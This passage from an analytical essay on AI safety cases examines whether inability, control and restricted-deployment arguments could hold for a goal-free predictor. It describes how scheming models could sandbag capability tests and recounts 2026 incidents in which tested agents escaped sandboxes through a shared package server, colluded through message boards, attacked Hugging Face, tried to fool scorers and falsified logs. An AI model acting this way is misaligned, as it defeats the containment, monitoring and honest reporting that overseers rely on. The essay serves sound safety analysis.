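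Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company heading for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if people could read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for the ones people read. This is the intended result, but users get a forecast for a world slightly different from their own.

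The design also restricts what people can ask. An oracle can learn to predict whether a medical treatment works only if somebody tries the treatment when an erasure occurs. And if the operators respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, the first oracle's answer may take into account that people will read the second oracle's answer.

Later work made the reasoning more precise. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to explain that the incentive disappears because the real world, in which people read the answer, no longer affects the reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. Fornasiere and colleagues draw on Armstrong and O'Rourke's work for the hypothetical questions in their training method.

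All of this assumes that the system wants the reward its designers chose. A counterfactual oracle has a goal, but its readers' actions can't serve that goal, so the design supports the goal-freeness claim with respect to the effects of the oracle's answers. If training produced a different goal, the design would offer almost no protection, because with erasures in 1 case out of 100, people would read 99% of the oracle's answers, which could be any length, and *f* would be close to 1.

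Erasures might occasionally expose such an oracle, since it can't predict which answers the software will hide. But if it gave ten manipulative answers, there would be only about a 10% chance that the software would hide any of them. A single wrong forecast would also be weak evidence of manipulation, because honest forecasts are sometimes wrong.

A developer could combine the two designs by rewarding the oracle only for unread answers and restricting it to a checked list. The list would then still limit the oracle if the reward failed to produce the intended motivation. The safety argument would have two legs, one about training and the other about what the system can send. Both would depend on Armstrong and O'Rourke's assumption that the box is perfect and that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. If the oracle had another way out, such as an unnoticed network connection,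 the list would not restrict it. If it could reach the software that scores it, it would no longer need accurate answers to earn its reward.

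## Safety cases for language models that argue from inability

Armstrong and O'Rourke's checked list should keep even an extremely capable oracle contained. Developers of language models have mostly argued instead that their systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe. If this inability argument is sound, it is a fallback leg, because a system that cannot do the harm cannot do it even if it has hidden goals. In 2024, when the argument was plausible for every existing model, three papers explained how to make it carefully. By September 2026 the argument had failed in cybersecurity for OpenAI's most capable model, and it was weakening in other areas.

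### Four reasons to think an AI system is safe

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, divide arguments for the safety of advanced AI into four types. They illustrate each with a reason why a robber will not steal a diamond:

- **Inability:** the robber is an infant. The AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- **Control:** the robber is in jail. The system might cause a catastrophe if it were unrestricted, but the developer's restrictions prevent it.
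- **Trustworthiness:** the robber does not steal. The system could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** the head of a security firm says the diamond is secure. A credible AI adviser judges the system to be safe.

The claim that the system has no goals is a trustworthiness argument, so it concerns *p*, while inability and control arguments concern *f*. Restricting an oracle to a checked list is a form of control.

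Clymer and colleagues consider inability arguments practical and potentially strong, but rate them weak on scalability. An AI system that could do half of all cognitive work could probably also earn money and copy itself across the internet, and an inability argument has to rule that out. They expect developers to rely first on inability, then control, then trustworthiness, and eventually deference.

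### A worked example from cybersecurity

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked through an inability argument for cyberattacks in detail. It has four steps:

1. The developer describes a way the AI could cause harm. In their example, a person without technical expertise uses it to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
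2. The developer chooses safe proxy tasks that require the same skills, such as exercises in which the solver breaks into a test system to find a hidden string of text.
3. Evaluators find out how non-experts and apprentices score with only an internet search, and set a threshold between them.
4. The AI attempts the tasks with the best prompts and tools the evaluators can find, and scores below the threshold.

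Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the least sophisticated attacks that could do serious harm. If the AI can't help with those, it is unlikely to help with harder ones.

The argument holds only if the developer has identified the right kinds of attack, the tasks predict real ability, the threshold is in the right place, and the evaluators have brought out the best the AI can do. Goemans and colleagues point out that commercial pressure could tempt evaluators to pick tasks on which the AI does badly. They treat each claim as either true or false, but suggest that later versions give each claim a probability and carry these probabilities through the argument.

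A developer could apply the same template to a predictor that writes explanations. The harm might be persuading an operator to switch off a safety control, and the threshold might be a skilled human's persuasiveness. But the AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested would already exceed that threshold, so the developer of a predictor with similar abilities would have to restrict what it can write.

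### Unable to scheme and unable to do harm

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, separate two things a system might be unable to do. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend, and divide the risk into three factors:

P(catastrophe through scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(catastrophe, if it schemes).

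A *scheming inability* argument is that P(can scheme) is small. To scheme, a system must realise that someone with opposing goals oversees it, and then play along, evade the oversight or try to change the overseer's mind. A *harm inability* argument is that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it schemed and had no restrictions. The abilities to test include sabotaging AI research and persuading powerful people to take extreme actions.

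For a predictor, P(can scheme) × P(will scheme) corresponds roughly to *p*, and the remaining factor to *f*. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being able to scheme, a 2% chance of scheming if it can, and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The total risk is 1 in 10,000. If a more capable successor can certainly scheme, still has a 2% chance of doing so, and would then have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk rises to 1 in 100.

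A model that cannot scheme can still cause harm. Balesni and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code under certain conditions. Such a model could do damage without being able to scheme, because a person supplied the plan. The developer therefore also has to show that nobody has tampered with the training data, or that the model could not do serious harm even if somebody had.

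In 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought frontier models were close to being able to scheme. They also thought developers could not yet base a safety case mainly on the absence of harmful goals, because researchers didn't agree on how to show that a model has none. LawZero's argument for the Scientist AI depends largely on a similar claim, although it relies on a different training method from those used for language models.

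### How the argument expires

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicted that inability arguments would eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems, as would control arguments that depend on a system's limited abilities. This has since happened in cybersecurity. OpenAI first treated one of its models as having "High" cyber capability in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for its upcoming model Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

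OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies a model as Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate assessments led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

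The inability leg failed on 7 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. An inability argument has to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so it fails as soon as the developer can no longer rule that ability out.

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra uses the next types of argument in Clymer and colleagues' sequence, control and trustworthiness. For control, the company cites safeguards against misuse. For trustworthiness, it reports simulated tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. This is a large improvement but limited evidence about hidden goals. Balesni and colleagues had warned that a scheming system might act on only 1 in 10,000 real opportunities, which a test of ordinary size would probably miss.

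The argument from inability is also weakening at Anthropic, though less visibly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. The version for general use has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. For those tasks, Anthropic relies on the safeguards rather than on the model's inability. Such safeguards can fail unnoticed. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers and retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons.

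A developer can also preserve an inability argument by changing which capability the model must lack. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could significantly help people who want to build them. It now covers only models that could substitute for scarce, world-leading human experts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, and that Anthropic calls the change a clarification in its system card but a revision in its policy. A more specific threshold may be easier to test. But if a model stays below the threshold only because the threshold was raised, the argument is weaker even though the model hasn't changed.

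The August commentary reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score so close to the maximum that the tests can't distinguish a fairly capable model from a dangerous one. Anthropic still rates the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence.

An inability argument can also become outdated while the model stays the same. Clymer and colleagues note that better scaffolding can substantially raise a model's abilities after release. They recommend a margin of safety, which developers can measure by testing easier versions of the dangerous task. For example, a model that can find a flaw only when someone points out the faulty file is still some way from attacking a network on its own. Developers also have to repeat the assessment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes the safety case in established industries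 as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system.

### Why the Scientist AI cannot rely on weakness

Inability arguments concern intelligence, one of the three pillars of agency. The Scientist AI is meant to be intelligent, so its designers cannot use an inability argument as a leg of its safety case. A predictor needs extensive knowledge of toxicology to be useful for judging whether a new compound will damage the liver, and much of that knowledge would also help it design a poison.

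The remaining, narrower claim is that the predictor could not use its abilities in the setting where people deploy it. Balesni and colleagues allow for this kind of harm inability. In their example, a model with superhuman powers of persuasion could not use them if it served only as a classifier and had no space to write out its reasoning. A Scientist AI that returned only a probability would be in a similar position.

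Clymer and colleagues would call this a control argument, because it depends on restrictions. It can still hold if the predictor learns more toxicology, but it fails if someone connects the predictor to software that acts on its answers, or if the predictor's isolation from networks and users is imperfect. Balesni and colleagues add that arguing from missing affordances becomes harder as systems grow more autonomous, because a system might acquire affordances nobody intended to give it.

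Limiting the output to numbers also has the drawback that developers would have no written reasoning to inspect if the model schemed. Balesni and colleagues distinguish scheming that is visible in a model's text, scheming that the text disguises, and hidden scheming without any intermediate text. A predictor that outputs only numbers could scheme only in the hidden way, which might be harder for it.

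### Deliberate underperformance

Capability tests show what a system can do only if it performs as well as it can. A system with hidden goals may have a reason to do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging, because developers are more likely to release a system that looks weak. A system without goals has no such reason, so the evidence for inability is most reliable when the claim that the system has no goals is true. The inability argument is needed as a fallback only if that claim is false, and in that case it loses much of its evidence.

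Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a predictor has hidden goals and, independently, a 50% chance that it could persuade an operator to switch off a safety control. The developer tests this ability and the predictor fails. Assume that:

- a predictor without the ability always fails;
- a predictor with the ability but no hidden goals fails 5% of the time, because the testers used poor prompts;
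- a predictor with both the ability and hidden goals fails 90% of the time, mostly on purpose.

The result lowers the chance that the predictor has the ability from 50% to about 5% if it has no hidden goals, but only to about 47% if it does. *f* depends on the 47%, not on the more reassuring figure of about 5.5% that a developer gets by averaging over both cases.

The result also raises the probability of the dangerous combination, in which the predictor has both hidden goals and the ability, from 0.5% to about 0.85%. A predictor with both would fail the test 90% of the time, compared with about 53% for predictors in general, so a failure counts slightly in favour of that combination. Favourable test results could backfire in a similar way in Littlewood and Wright's model. The size and direction of the effect depend on the numbers. If a predictor with hidden goals sandbagged only a quarter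 of the time, failing the test would make the combination less likely.

Goemans and colleagues treat sandbagging as hypothetical, and as less relevant to a safety case that deals only with misuse. That was reasonable for their purpose, because the main danger in such a case comes from the user. But a fallback argument meant to hold even if the model has hidden goals must assume that the model itself is the adversary.

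Balesni and colleagues suggest that a developer might show that a system cannot sandbag, for example because it cannot scheme. They recognise that this argument is circular if it relies on a test of an ability that sandbagging requires. A system could deliberately underperform on a test of scheming, so a low score would not prove that it hadn't sandbagged. Developers can also monitor a system's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging, provided that the system can't hide or disguise that reasoning.

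### Training a system to show its abilities

The best reply to the sandbagging problem is to fine-tune a copy of the model on examples of people doing the task well, then test it on new examples of the same kind. Training changes the weights in whatever way improves performance, so it should be hard for a model that already has the ability to keep failing. Goemans and colleagues argue that a scheming model could evade this only after a sudden, large jump in its abilities.

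In the earlier example, suppose such training cut the failure rate of a capable predictor with hidden goals from 90% to 10%. If a predictor with hidden goals then failed the test, the chance that it had the ability would be about 9% instead of 47%. The probability of the dangerous combination would fall from 0.5% to about 0.1%, so the test would again provide real evidence of safety.

This depends on several assumptions, which Balesni and colleagues set out:

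- **The model cannot resist the training.** A sufficiently advanced model might influence how training changes its own weights, which researchers call gradient hacking. In 2024, this seemed far beyond existing models.
- **The examples are at least as good as the model's best performance.** If they come from a weaker source, or from a model that was itself sandbagging, training may teach the copy to do worse.
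- **The examples suit the model.** A model might be best at solving physics problems by simulation. If all the examples use algebra, training could steer it away from the method it is best at.
- **The test resembles the training.** This is easy to arrange for single answers to multiple-choice questions. In a task with many steps, the model's own earlier steps gradually lead it away from the training examples, and it might notice the difference and start to underperform.

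Reinforcement learning does not need expert demonstrations, because it rewards the model for success instead of giving it examples to copy. But it can only reward behaviour that the model tries, and a sandbagging model may never attempt the task properly. Clymer and colleagues therefore regard failure under this kind of training as weaker evidence of inability.

Testing a series of models of different sizes can also help detect sandbagging. If performance rises steadily with size and then drops for the largest model, that model may be underperforming on purpose. This test requires that the ability grow predictably with size and that the models be otherwise comparable. It would probably miss a model that underperformed just enough to stay on the trend.

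Predictors are easier to test for hidden ability in one respect, because their basic output is a single answer and the true answer to many scientific questions is on record. Researchers could fine-tune a copy of the Scientist AI on half of a set of unpublished toxicology results, then test both the copy and the original on the other half. If the copy did much better, they would have reason to ask whether the original had been giving worse answers than it could.

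Harmful abilities may be harder to elicit from predictors. The Scientist AI is supposed to surpass human experts, so at some point people could no longer supply examples as good as its best performance. Eliciting persuasion would also mean rewarding a copy of the model for its effect on readers, which LawZero's training method forbids. The developers would have to keep that copy strictly separate from the system they deploy, and its abilities after such training might differ from the original's.

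### Anthropic's risk reports

In Anthropic's published risk reports, the absence of dangerous goals is one of several claims. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by the company's models as of summer 2025. Sabotage here means misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

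Anthropic's pilot report (2025) expresses only moderate confidence that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals, and similar confidence that it could not carry out complex sabotage undetected. It also cites the chance of catching a misbehaving model and the obstacles specific to each path to a catastrophe. These are strong reasons to doubt that a model would succeed at long, covert plans, but weaker reasons to rule out single harmful acts, which require less skill and no lasting goal. LawZero's argument has a similar gap for single mistaken predictions.

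Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, organises its argument around numbered claims, including these:

1. **Prior expectations.** Earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty researchers have had in producing coherently or subtly misaligned models on purpose all suggest that dangerous goals are unlikely.
2. **Alignment assessment.** Tests before release found no coherent dangerous goals, and only limited misalignment that depended on context.
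3. **Inability to undermine the assessment.** The model was not reliable enough on complex tasks to have deceived the people testing it.

Here inability is a premise that supports the evidence about goals rather than a separate leg, because the alignment assessment is weak evidence if the model could have faked its results. If the evidence for inability came only from tests on which the model might have sandbagged, the claims about alignment and inability would each depend on the other. The claim about prior expectations helps to avoid this circularity, since evidence about training incentives does not depend on how the model behaved in a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first to cover the whole company, used the same claims.

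As models improved, the relevant abilities became more specific. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) examines opaque reasoning (reasoning that does not appear in the model's text), keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively. A covert saboteur would need these skills, and a model could lack them while being very good at ordinary programming.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) argues largely by comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had assessed as very low. Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and had no new worrying tendencies. The comparison saves work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

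### Stated risk levels and outside reviews

Anthropic's stated level of risk has risen over its series of reports. In October 2025 it was "very low, but not fully negligible", and the Opus 4.6 report reached almost the same conclusion. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz quotes the July 2026 level for that model as very low but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. In August, Anthropic's second overall risk report changed the stated risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

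These levels are words, so a developer cannot put them into the rule *p* × *f* ≤ *r*. Avoiding numbers is reasonable, since Balesni and colleagues expected numerical estimates made with current methods to be badly calibrated, and Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold because nobody could reliably evaluate a quantitative one. But readers can't tell whether "low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and the difference determines how much confidence in goal-freeness the argument needs.

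METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of the reports with access to material that Anthropic did not publish. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR endorsed the overall conclusion but had concerns about some arguments and evidence. On Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

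That last reason is a useful addition because it does not come from Anthropic's tests of goals or abilities. It is good evidence that the model does not misbehave often, but weaker evidence that it is not waiting for a rare opportunity to do so. It also becomes available only after release, too late to help decide whether to release the model.

METR was more critical of the argument that the models could not automate research, which is closer to a pure inability argument. In its updated review, METR (2026) doubted the survey evidence because its own research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. It also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August report that AI had made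 its internal research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe the speed had doubled.

The August report had no comparable outside check when it appeared. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review but had not, and he recommends one next time.

### What carries over to a predictor

Anthropic's models are agents that write most of the company's new production code, so they have far more ways to cause harm than a predictor does. A predictor's limited affordances may therefore give it a lower *f*. The evidence about training incentives could also be stronger for a predictor, because LawZero's method never rewards it for the effects of its answers, whereas developers train agents to complete tasks.

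Other parts of Anthropic's argument would be harder to reuse for a new kind of predictor. There are no earlier models to base expectations on, and its designers could not argue that it is too unreliable on complex tasks to deceive its testers, since they want it to reason reliably about complex matters.

The absence of known incidents after release would be weak evidence that a predictor has no hidden goals, weaker than it would be for an agent. When an agent breaks into a computer system, somebody may notice within days, but if a predictor slightly understates the danger of certain experiments, its answers could look like ordinary errors for years.

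## Restricted deployment and the isolation failures of 2026

A developer who cannot argue that a predictor is too weak to cause a catastrophe can still argue that its deployment gives it no way to do so. This restricted-deployment leg usually combines four restrictions:

- Only vetted people can use the predictor.
- It has no tools and no network connection.
- It accepts only certain kinds of question.
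- People decide what to do with its answers.

Developers can also limit which answers a system gives, as when an oracle must choose from a checked list. Without such a list, the leg depends on how people set up and use the predictor.

### LawZero's limits on questions

Fornasiere and colleagues write that access to the Scientist AI will have to be restricted and regulated, because people could misuse it even if it has no goals. They are still optimistic about offering a public version and think two limits on questions may be enough to make it safe.

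Under one limit, users can ask questions only in "fact mode", the form used in the training data for known facts rather than for things somebody merely said. To predict what a person would say, the system would have to imitate that person, which could make it behave like an agent.

The other limit rules out questions about what agents would do, because a user could otherwise disguise a request for imitation as a question of fact. In LawZero's example, the user asks what an expert chemist would in fact do in the user's position to synthesise LSD, and an accurate answer would be a recipe.

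It is hard to say exactly which questions this second limit excludes. Whether a bank will fail this week depends on what its depositors do, and whether a drug works in practice depends partly on whether patients take it. A ban on every question that involves human behaviour would exclude much of economics and medicine. In LawZero's design, a second instance of the Scientist AI would screen the questions, so the system itself would judge borderline cases.

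### Which restrictions would hold against hidden goals

Limiting which questions users can ask can stop them from getting harmful instructions, but a predictor with hidden goals could still do harm by answering permitted questions wrongly. For example, a filter working as intended would allow a toxicologist to ask whether a compound damages the liver, because the question is factual and concerns no agent, but the predictor could understate the risk.

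| Restriction | Against misuse | Against hidden goals |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted users | Strong if the vetting is good | Weak, because honest users also act on false answers |
| Factual questions only | Useful | Weak, because the predictor can answer them falsely |
| No questions about agents | Useful | Weak, for the same reason |
| Filter run by a second instance | Useful | Weak, because both instances may have the same goals |
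| No tools or network | Limited, because users can act on the answers themselves | Strong if the isolation holds |
| People decide | Limited, because the malicious user is the one deciding | Depends on whether people can recognise a bad answer |

Vetting users could even make false answers more dangerous. A predictor that serves only government laboratories has few readers, but each can do far more with an answer than an ordinary user could.

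A developer who counts every restriction as a layer of protection against hidden goals will therefore overestimate the strength of this leg. Most of the protection comes from isolation and from the people who act on the answers. Those people may be open to persuasion, so much depends on how reliable isolation is in practice.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were meant to keep them off the internet and prevent them from communicating with each other. The agents installed software through an internal package server.

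Many agents shared that server, which had its own internet connection for downloading packages. Agents found that they could use the server to leave notes for each other, and later exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. Keeping the agents apart and keeping them offline both depended on this one server, which is the kind of shared flaw that the common-cause probability *c* describes.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had unintentionally impossible tasks, and they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

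These figures are approximate. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

OpenAI's monitoring did not make up for the failed isolation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI's own account gives the sequence:

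- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **4 July:** the agents' activity overloaded the package server and put it out of service.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed the tests after blocking the routes it knew about.
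- **8 July:** agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again.
- **20 July:** OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which had disclosed the break-in four days earlier.

Some agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found successful small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. A developer whose fallback relies on logs still needs to keep them where the system cannot alter them.

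OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls, and that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. Littlewood and Rushby's analysis of reactors supports this advice, provided the controls really are independent.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. According to the test instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests.

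The models could therefore attack real systems without breaking out of anything, and they did so with basic techniques. In one case, a malicious software package ran on 15 computers. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the open connection until the review in late July. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not detected the break-ins.

Infosecurity Magazine reported that the first review also missed a January incident, which came to light in September. Anthropic then extended its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

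Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. By September, it thought the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

When Anthropic ran new monitors on the old transcripts, those that read the model's reasoning missed the case Anthropic considered most worrying, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. A reviewer who relies on a predictor's explanations could make a similar mistake.

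The isolation failed in every run where the connection was open, whether or not the model tried to use it. The six runs out of 141,006 are only those in which a model broke into a real organisation, so they don't give the isolation's failure rate. A developer estimating *f* has to assume that a predictor with hidden goals would look for an open connection.

Other developers have had similar failures. *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that a Meta model reached the internet and hacked another company, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test.

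### How far the incidents apply to a predictor

These incidents are only indirect evidence about a predictor, because the systems involved were agents with tools that let them run commands, and their task was to break into computers. The Claude models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run. Both companies had also turned off safeguards they use in their products. In later ExploitGym tests, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a factor of 100.

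A predictor that only returns a probability cannot run commands, so an open network connection would be of little use to it by itself. It is also easier to isolate because it needs only a way to receive questions and return answers. Its developer can refuse many of the exceptions that make an agent's isolation fragile, such as the package server OpenAI needed because its agents had to install software.

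The incidents are more informative about the people who set up the isolation. A restricted-deployment leg depends on the computer being isolated, and two leading developers wrongly believed that their tests were. They had strong reasons to get it right, since they were testing models' ability to attack computers. A predictor's developer would rely on similar staff, software and contractors, and might be less careful because the predictor seems harmless.

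An unnoticed connection could also become dangerous later. For example, if the predictor had hidden goals and someone gave it a tool for running calculations, it might be able to use the connection through that tool.

### Restrictions as promises about the future

The restrictions also have to last as long as the deployment. A developer can show before release that a predictor has no network connection, but cannot show that nobody will add one next year, so the restriction is partly a promise about future conduct. OpenAI's technical report notes that production environments change quickly, and that security gaps often come from human error or from several seemingly unrelated changes. It recommends testing security guarantees continuously rather than establishing them only once.

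This promise becomes harder to keep as more sites use the predictor. Suppose the chance that somebody breaks the isolation at any one site is 1% per year. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one across ten sites over five years is about 40%. If the predictor has hidden goals, the copies at all ten sites have them, so one failure may be enough to cause harm.

The developer may also lift the restrictions on purpose. LawZero is already researching agentic systems built on the predictor, and its safety case does not cover those systems. *AI Safety*, which Bengio co-wrote, describes a program that plans and proposes a software patch. The predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The deployment software then compares these estimates with fixed thresholds and may allow the patch without a person's approval.

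This might be a good use of a predictor, but the whole system would no longer meet either the "no tools" or the "people decide" restriction. The developer would need a new safety case, because a leg that relied on those restrictions would no longer apply.

### Commercial pressure to add agency

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that pressure to remove such restrictions is hard to avoid. A tool AI gives people information and leaves the actions to them. Branwen expected agents to outcompete tools for two reasons. Agents are more useful economically because they don't have to wait for a person at each step. They can also become more intelligent because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations and experiments to run.

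The economic reason is persuasive for tasks that require speed. If a company's agents take 1,000 actions a minute, no human can read the predictor's assessment of each one. The company will either automate the decision or stop using the predictor for that purpose. The pressure to automate is weaker for decisions that people already make slowly, such as whether to begin a clinical trial.

One reply is that governments can regulate access. Fornasiere and colleagues already expect this to be necessary to prevent misuse, and a licence could also forbid customers to connect the predictor to tools. Pharmacies sell some medicines only on prescription, although they would earn more without that rule, so commercial pressure does not always prevent restrictions. Common rules on containment also have some support. Karadeglija reports that an international group of scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey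 Hinton, has called for models with cyber capabilities to be disconnected from the internet in the short term. The group also wants an international body to standardise best practices.

Regulation is a good answer to the claim that the restrictions must eventually disappear, but it adds the premise that governments will enforce the rules for as long as the predictor is in use, even when companies ask for exemptions.

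Rules that cover only the predictor would also leave competitors free to sell agents. That would make the world more dangerous and might draw customers away from the predictor, but it would not by itself make the predictor less safe. The restricted-deployment leg fails only if the developer relaxes the restrictions to win those customers back, or if customers bypass them.

### What the containment theorem proves

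A more fundamental objection is that nobody can guarantee containment even if everyone follows the rules. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. Their proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem, which showed that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop.

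The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a perfect harm checker exists.
2. Take any program, and write a second program that runs the first in a harmless simulation and then does something harmful if the first one stops.
3. The second program causes harm only if the first one stops.
4. The checker's verdict on the second program therefore reveals whether the first one stops.
5. This would work for every program, which contradicts Turing's result, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

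Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that such a system could run any program. Checking everything it might do would then require a checker that works for all programs.

Some programs can be checked despite the theorem. An engineer could easily verify that a program that adds two numbers and stops will not open a dam's floodgates. It is much harder to check a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the floodgates if it finds one. To decide whether this program is harmful, a checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742. But the engineer could refuse to run the program, or disconnect it from the dam.

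The developer of a predictor can use each of these options. They can limit the number of calculations per answer so that the predictor always stops. They can also reject any design that is too complicated to assess, because the theorem rules out only a checker that is never wrong in either direction. If the predictor's only connection to the outside is a circuit that transmits one number, the developer can verify the circuit without determining what the predictor might compute.

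Assurance is still not easy, because a calculation that always stops can be far too large to analyse. This difficulty is a practical one with a particular system, and the theorem does not show that it is insurmountable.

The theorem applies more directly to a predictor that serves as a guardrail for arbitrary code. If the predictor must either approve or reject every program an agent submits, it will sometimes approve a harmful one or reject a harmless one, however honest and intelligent it is. A developer can accept more false rejections to get fewer false approvals, but the guardrail will then block more useful work, which adds to the commercial pressure to loosen it.

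## How much confidence in goal-freeness each argument requires

The arguments for trusting a predictor differ in how sure its developer must be that the predictor has no hidden goals. This section compares them using a hypothetical predictor that estimates how likely new compounds are to damage the liver. Its developer accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that hidden goals will cause a catastrophe during deployment, such as a poisonous drug reaching millions of patients. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

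For that target, the confidence required by the rule *p* × *f* ≤ *r* depends only on *f*, the probability that every fallback fails if the predictor has hidden goals.

| *f* | Highest acceptable *p* | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no fallback) | 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 5,000 | 99.98% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 99% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10 | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | None |

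Confidence of 99% allows a hundred times as much doubt as 99.99%, though the two figures look similar. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) advise telling executives how likely a harm is rather than how likely they are to avoid it, because the positive wording may encourage risk-taking. By that advice, the developer should report a 1 in 100 chance of hidden goals instead of 99% confidence that there are none.

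### Where each argument falls on the scale

Nobody has measured *f* for a predictor like this one, so only rough positions are defensible.

| Argument | Likely *f* | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|
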